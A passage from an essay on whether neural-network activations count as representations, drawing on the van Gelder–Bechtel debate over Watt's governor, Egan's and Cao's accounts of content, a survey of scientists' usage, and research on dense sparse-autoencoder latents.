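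However, an internal target explains only part of the model's success. The match between pointer and address explains why the head retrieves "milk", but the answer is correct only if the model stored "milk" with the label for the cup. To explain that, we have to relate the labels to the story. For the character count, we need such a relation from the start, because the number of characters on the line is a fact about the text.

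## Is the difference one of kind, of degree or of description?

Two people can agree about everything a device does and still disagree about whether one of its parts represents anything. Philosophers have disagreed in this way about a steam engine since 1995, and some think the answer depends partly on what we want to explain. If so, "gate" and "representation" may sometimes describe the same facts about an activation.

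### The arms of a steam engine's governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed when its load changes. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms fall and the valve opens.

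In 1995, the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used the governor to argue that a mind might work without representations. He described the movement of the arms with an equation:

acceleration of θ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r · (rate of change of θ)

θ is the arms' angle from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, and n is the gearing between the engine and the spindle. The other constants are gravity g, the arms' length l and the friction r. At a steady speed, the arms come to rest where the first two terms are equal:

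cos θ = g / (l n² ω²)

If the arms are half a metre long and n is 1, a speed of 5 radians per second gives an angle of 38 degrees, and a speed of 6 gives 57 degrees. The angle therefore carries exact information about a steady speed, and the valve responds to the angle.

Van Gelder nevertheless denied that the angle represents the speed. He pointed out that people usually explain the governor without mentioning representations, so the notion seems to add nothing. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that they rely on the notion without using the word. The valve can't respond to the speed directly, so Watt added the arms, which turn the speed into an angle that the linkage can use. Van Gelder also said that a correlation isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, but argued that the governor also has a consumer, the valve, which uses the angle.

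Van Gelder then questioned the correlation between the arms' angle and the engine's speed, because the arms lag behind the engine. If the speed jumps from 5 to 6, the arms pass through 50 degrees on the way to 57, and at that moment the valve is set for a speed of about 5.5. Bechtel treats this as an ordinary case of misrepresentation. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too complex to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand for something it also influences.

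Van Gelder assumes that a state represents something only if saying so explains more than the equations do. Bechtel assumes that a state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and a consumer uses the state for that reason. An experiment on the governor couldn't settle who is right. If someone held the arms at 57 degrees while the engine turned at 5 radians per second, both philosophers would expect the valve to close too far and the engine to slow down.

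Bechtel later went further in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks* (2011), arguing that every control system must use representations because it has to carry information about whatever it regulates. He added that a controller's states would count as representations even if the controller had evolved by chance, so his account no longer depended on the history that Dretske and Millikan require.

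On this view, the forget gate of an LSTM is a representation, because it carries information about whether the main verb is still to come and the network uses it to regulate a memory. A constant still doesn't qualify, such as the length of the governor's arms. It appears in van Gelder's equation, and the governor needs arms of some length, but the length carries no information about the engine's speed. Van Gelder's premise would probably exclude the forget gate as well, since multiplying the old memory by f seems to explain everything the gate does to it.

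### Content as part of an explanation

The philosopher Frances Egan separates a computational theory of a mechanism from what she calls a gloss on it. The theory specifies which mathematical function the mechanism computes, and under the theory the mechanism's states stand for the function's inputs and outputs. The gloss adds more familiar content, such as "there is an edge here", to show how computing the function helps an organism do something we want to explain.

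For Egan, this familiar content depends partly on our interests. The question of whether activity in a frog's brain means "frog food" or "small moving object" may then have no single right answer. Someone who studies how frogs feed might use the first description and someone who studies frog vision might use the second, without disagreeing about how the frog's brain works.

Egan could describe a forget gate as just a multiplication when explaining how one memory value changes, and add the gloss "the verb is still to come" when explaining how the network gets grammar right. Whether the gate counts as a representation would then depend on what we are explaining, rather than on what kind of state it is. But the gloss has to fit the computation. In the three-unit network described earlier, the constant a stands for the number 5 in Egan's mathematical sense. A gloss that interpreted it as information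 about the input would explain nothing, because the constant is the same for every input.

Rosa Cao, a philosopher who co-wrote *Use and usability*, also ties representation to explanation. In her view, whether the brain contains representations depends on what we mean by the word and what we want representations to do, both causally and in our explanations. She wants explanations that mention representations to be distinctive, so renaming a cause we already understand isn't enough.

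On Cao's view, gates still differ from representations, but where we draw the line depends on what we are trying to explain. To explain why a memory unit kept its value at the word "car", we only need to know that the forget gate was near 1. To explain why the network retains the subject's number across phrases of different lengths and structures, we also need to know how the signals controlling the gate relate to the verb. Baker and colleagues, including Cao, accept that there may be no single concept of representation that even they could all agree on.

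On either view, a label has to help explain something, and an ablation alone can't show that it does.

### What a wrong state explains

A realist holds that a state's content is a fact about the system that doesn't depend on our interests. One of the best arguments for this is that incorrect content can explain errors. Bechtel's main example in 2011, the circadian clock, illustrates the argument better than the governor does. Circadian clocks are processes inside cells, and they repeat about every 24 hours. Light synchronises them with the day, and other processes in the body use them for timing.

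Suppose someone who normally wakes at 7 am, eats dinner at 7 pm and goes to bed at 11 pm flies from London to New York, where it is five hours earlier. The next day they wake at 2 am, want dinner at 2 pm and feel ready for bed at 6 pm. A biologist could trace the causes of each event without mentioning content. But if we say that the body's clock wrongly indicates London time, we also explain why all three events come five hours too early.

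A sceptic about the clock's content could reply that the clock causes all three events, and that a common cause is enough to explain the common shift. The realist can answer that we only know the clock is five hours wrong by comparing it with local time, and that this comparison relates the clock's state to its target. Egan could accept the comparison and count it as part of the gloss. The realist and Egan would then disagree about whether the relation belongs to the traveller or to our explanation, but both would predict that any other behaviour governed by the clock will also be about five hours early.

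The governor's arms control only the valve. If they hang too low, the valve opens too far, and we can predict little else by saying that the arms misrepresent the speed. This may be one reason why the governor is so hard to classify. A forget gate is similar, because it directly affects only one memory. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more like the clock. If the count is five characters too low, the model should overestimate the room left on the line by five characters, whether the next word is "tin" or "aluminum".

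A realist can therefore treat the difference between a gate and a representation as partly one of degree. Attributing content to an activation explains little if a wrong value has only one immediate effect, and more if it leads to many different errors. But a constant, such as a massive activation, falls outside this scale because there is nothing it could misrepresent.

### How researchers use the word

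One way to try to settle the matter is to ask how scientists use the word "representation". Favela and Machery (2023) did this in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveying neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. They sent more than 14,000 emails and advertised the survey online, and 736 people completed it.

The participants read short descriptions of experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, such as faces and houses. They then rated six statements on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The statements said that the brain activity represented the pictures, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them. Each of the four studies examined a different aspect of representation:

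| What the study examined | Result for neuroscientists and psychologists |
|---|---|
| Whether a single neuron or a whole brain area responded | Little difference |
| Whether the area responded only to faces, or to houses too | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if it responded only to faces; neuroscientists showed no significant difference |
| Whether the response merely correlated with faces, or the area also belonged to a larger network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
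| Whether a face area that once responded to a house had made an error | Unwilling, on average, to call it an error |

A large majority in each discipline said that cognition involves representations. But neuroscientists and psychologists, on average, neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain activity in these examples represented the pictures. They were more willing to say that the activity responded to the pictures, processed them or carried information about them. Most answers were close to the average, so the neutral result wasn't due to two opposing camps cancelling out. Philosophers answered similarly, though they were less reluctant to speak of error.

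Favela and Machery suspect that the concept of representation is too imprecise for some of its scientific uses, and they discuss reforming or abandoning it. They warn that without a clearer concept, researchers may argue fruitlessly about whether a given part of the brain represents something. In their third study, the most relevant to ablations, telling participants about the wider network did not detectably change their willingness to say "represents", although philosophers generally count something as a representation only if the system uses it.

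However, the participants may simply have wanted more evidence. We can know that an area belongs to a network for recognising faces without knowing which information later areas take from it. A single response to a house need not be an error, because the area might detect a shape that houses and faces sometimes share. The survey was also about brains, so people who study language models might answer differently.

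In a published commentary on the paper, Richmond (2023) calls its conclusion premature. Richmond objects to the assumption that the concept of representation has no legitimate role in brain science unless it clearly sorts neural activity into representations and everything else. Ben Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, objects to the term "mainstream representationalism" because it may describe only the wide use of a word, and it isn't clear what the people who use that word are committed to. *Representation crisis* (2024) welcomes the study from a different position. It holds that people develop mental representations through a lifetime in a particular culture, and that neural processes aren't computations.

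Favela and Machery have since suggested that it may be acceptable for researchers to use "representation" in slightly different ways, perhaps because this helps disciplines communicate. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, Egan, Cao and the neuroscientist John Krakauer wrote responses. If these different uses are acceptable, a researcher who labels an activation has even more reason to specify which sense of the word the evidence supports.

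### Signals that are almost always on

The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which are among the most common tools in interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and researchers hope each latent is active only when some recognisable feature is present.

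Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and researchers have suspected that these "dense" latents are a by-product of training the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), using the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of equally many non-dense latents, dense ones still appeared. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the residual stream, though this test doesn't show what the model uses it for.

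Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also found that many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to describe a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. They then assigned functions to some of the dense latents, using different kinds of evidence for each.

Some latents appear to track position in the text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues compared the activations along each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the beginning of the text. They classified a latent as tracking position if the rank correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Adding artificial line breaks didn't affect the latents that track paragraphs, which suggests that these latents follow real paragraph breaks and not just the line-break symbol. This is good evidence about what information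 the latents carry, but it doesn't establish that later layers use that information.

Other latents regulate the entropy of the output. Like the entropy neurons discussed earlier, they lie largely in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. Removing one pair of these latents lowered the entropy, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the divisor in the final normalisation. As with those neurons, this doesn't show whether the latents represent how reliable a prediction is. Some other latents in the same directions had hardly any effect on entropy.

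A third group, in the middle layers, seems to stand for different things in different texts. One pair of latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues strengthened one latent or the other while the model continued a text, then asked a second language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The second model rated 4.3 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71.1 percent when they came from other texts.

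Part of that difference is unsurprising, because a continuation is likely to share topics with the text it continues. But strengthening a latent in several such pairs tended to shift the continuation towards the topic that the latent was associated with in that text. These latents may work like the slots discussed earlier, whose contents change from one question to the next. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues say they can't rule out that the latents have a fixed but very abstract meaning.

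They also explain less than half of the dense latents. Some may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. An autoencoder can rebuild the same activations from different sets of directions, so other latents may combine several dense signals and therefore have more than one role.

### One vector with several roles

Suppose a model's residual stream has only two entries. The first is always 10, and the second is 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular. RMSNorm rescales the vector, and a later unit then uses the second entry to choose the verb. We can change either entry in a sentence with a plural subject:

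| Change | Vector | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1) | (1.41, 0.14) |
| Set the first entry to zero | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Set the second entry to its average | (10, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| Copy the second entry from a singular subject | (10, −1) | (1.41, −0.14) |

The first entry sets the scale, and without it the signal for the subject's number becomes ten times as strong. Only the second entry carries information about the subject. Replacing the whole vector with zero would remove both entries, so it couldn't show which one the model needed or why.

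The second entry also has two uses. The unit that chooses the verb uses the entry's sign, which indicates whether the subject is plural. RMSNorm squares the entry to calculate the vector's length, so 1 and −1 have the same effect on the scale. The entry can therefore represent the subject's number for the verb unit while only adding slightly to the length for RMSNorm.

An autoencoder might describe the same vector with two latents whose directions lie halfway between the original entries. The latents would have values of 7.78 and 6.36 for a plural subject, and the other way round for a singular one. Both would always be active, and both would carry information about the subject's number, although most of each value would come from the constant. If we subtract the average, 7.07, from each, only the variable part remains: 0.71 and −0.71 for a plural subject, with the signs reversed for a singular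 one.

Williams and colleagues argue that a network has no single correct division into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. In this example, both descriptions are mathematically correct, but the original entries are more useful because they let us change the subject's number without changing the scale. Changing either mixed latent alone would change both.

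We can therefore answer the question "does this vector represent anything?" only after we specify a component, a consumer and a task. The second entry represents the subject's number for the unit that chooses between "falls" and "fall". In the past tense, the verb is "fell" for both singular and plural subjects, so the unit doesn't need the entry to choose it.
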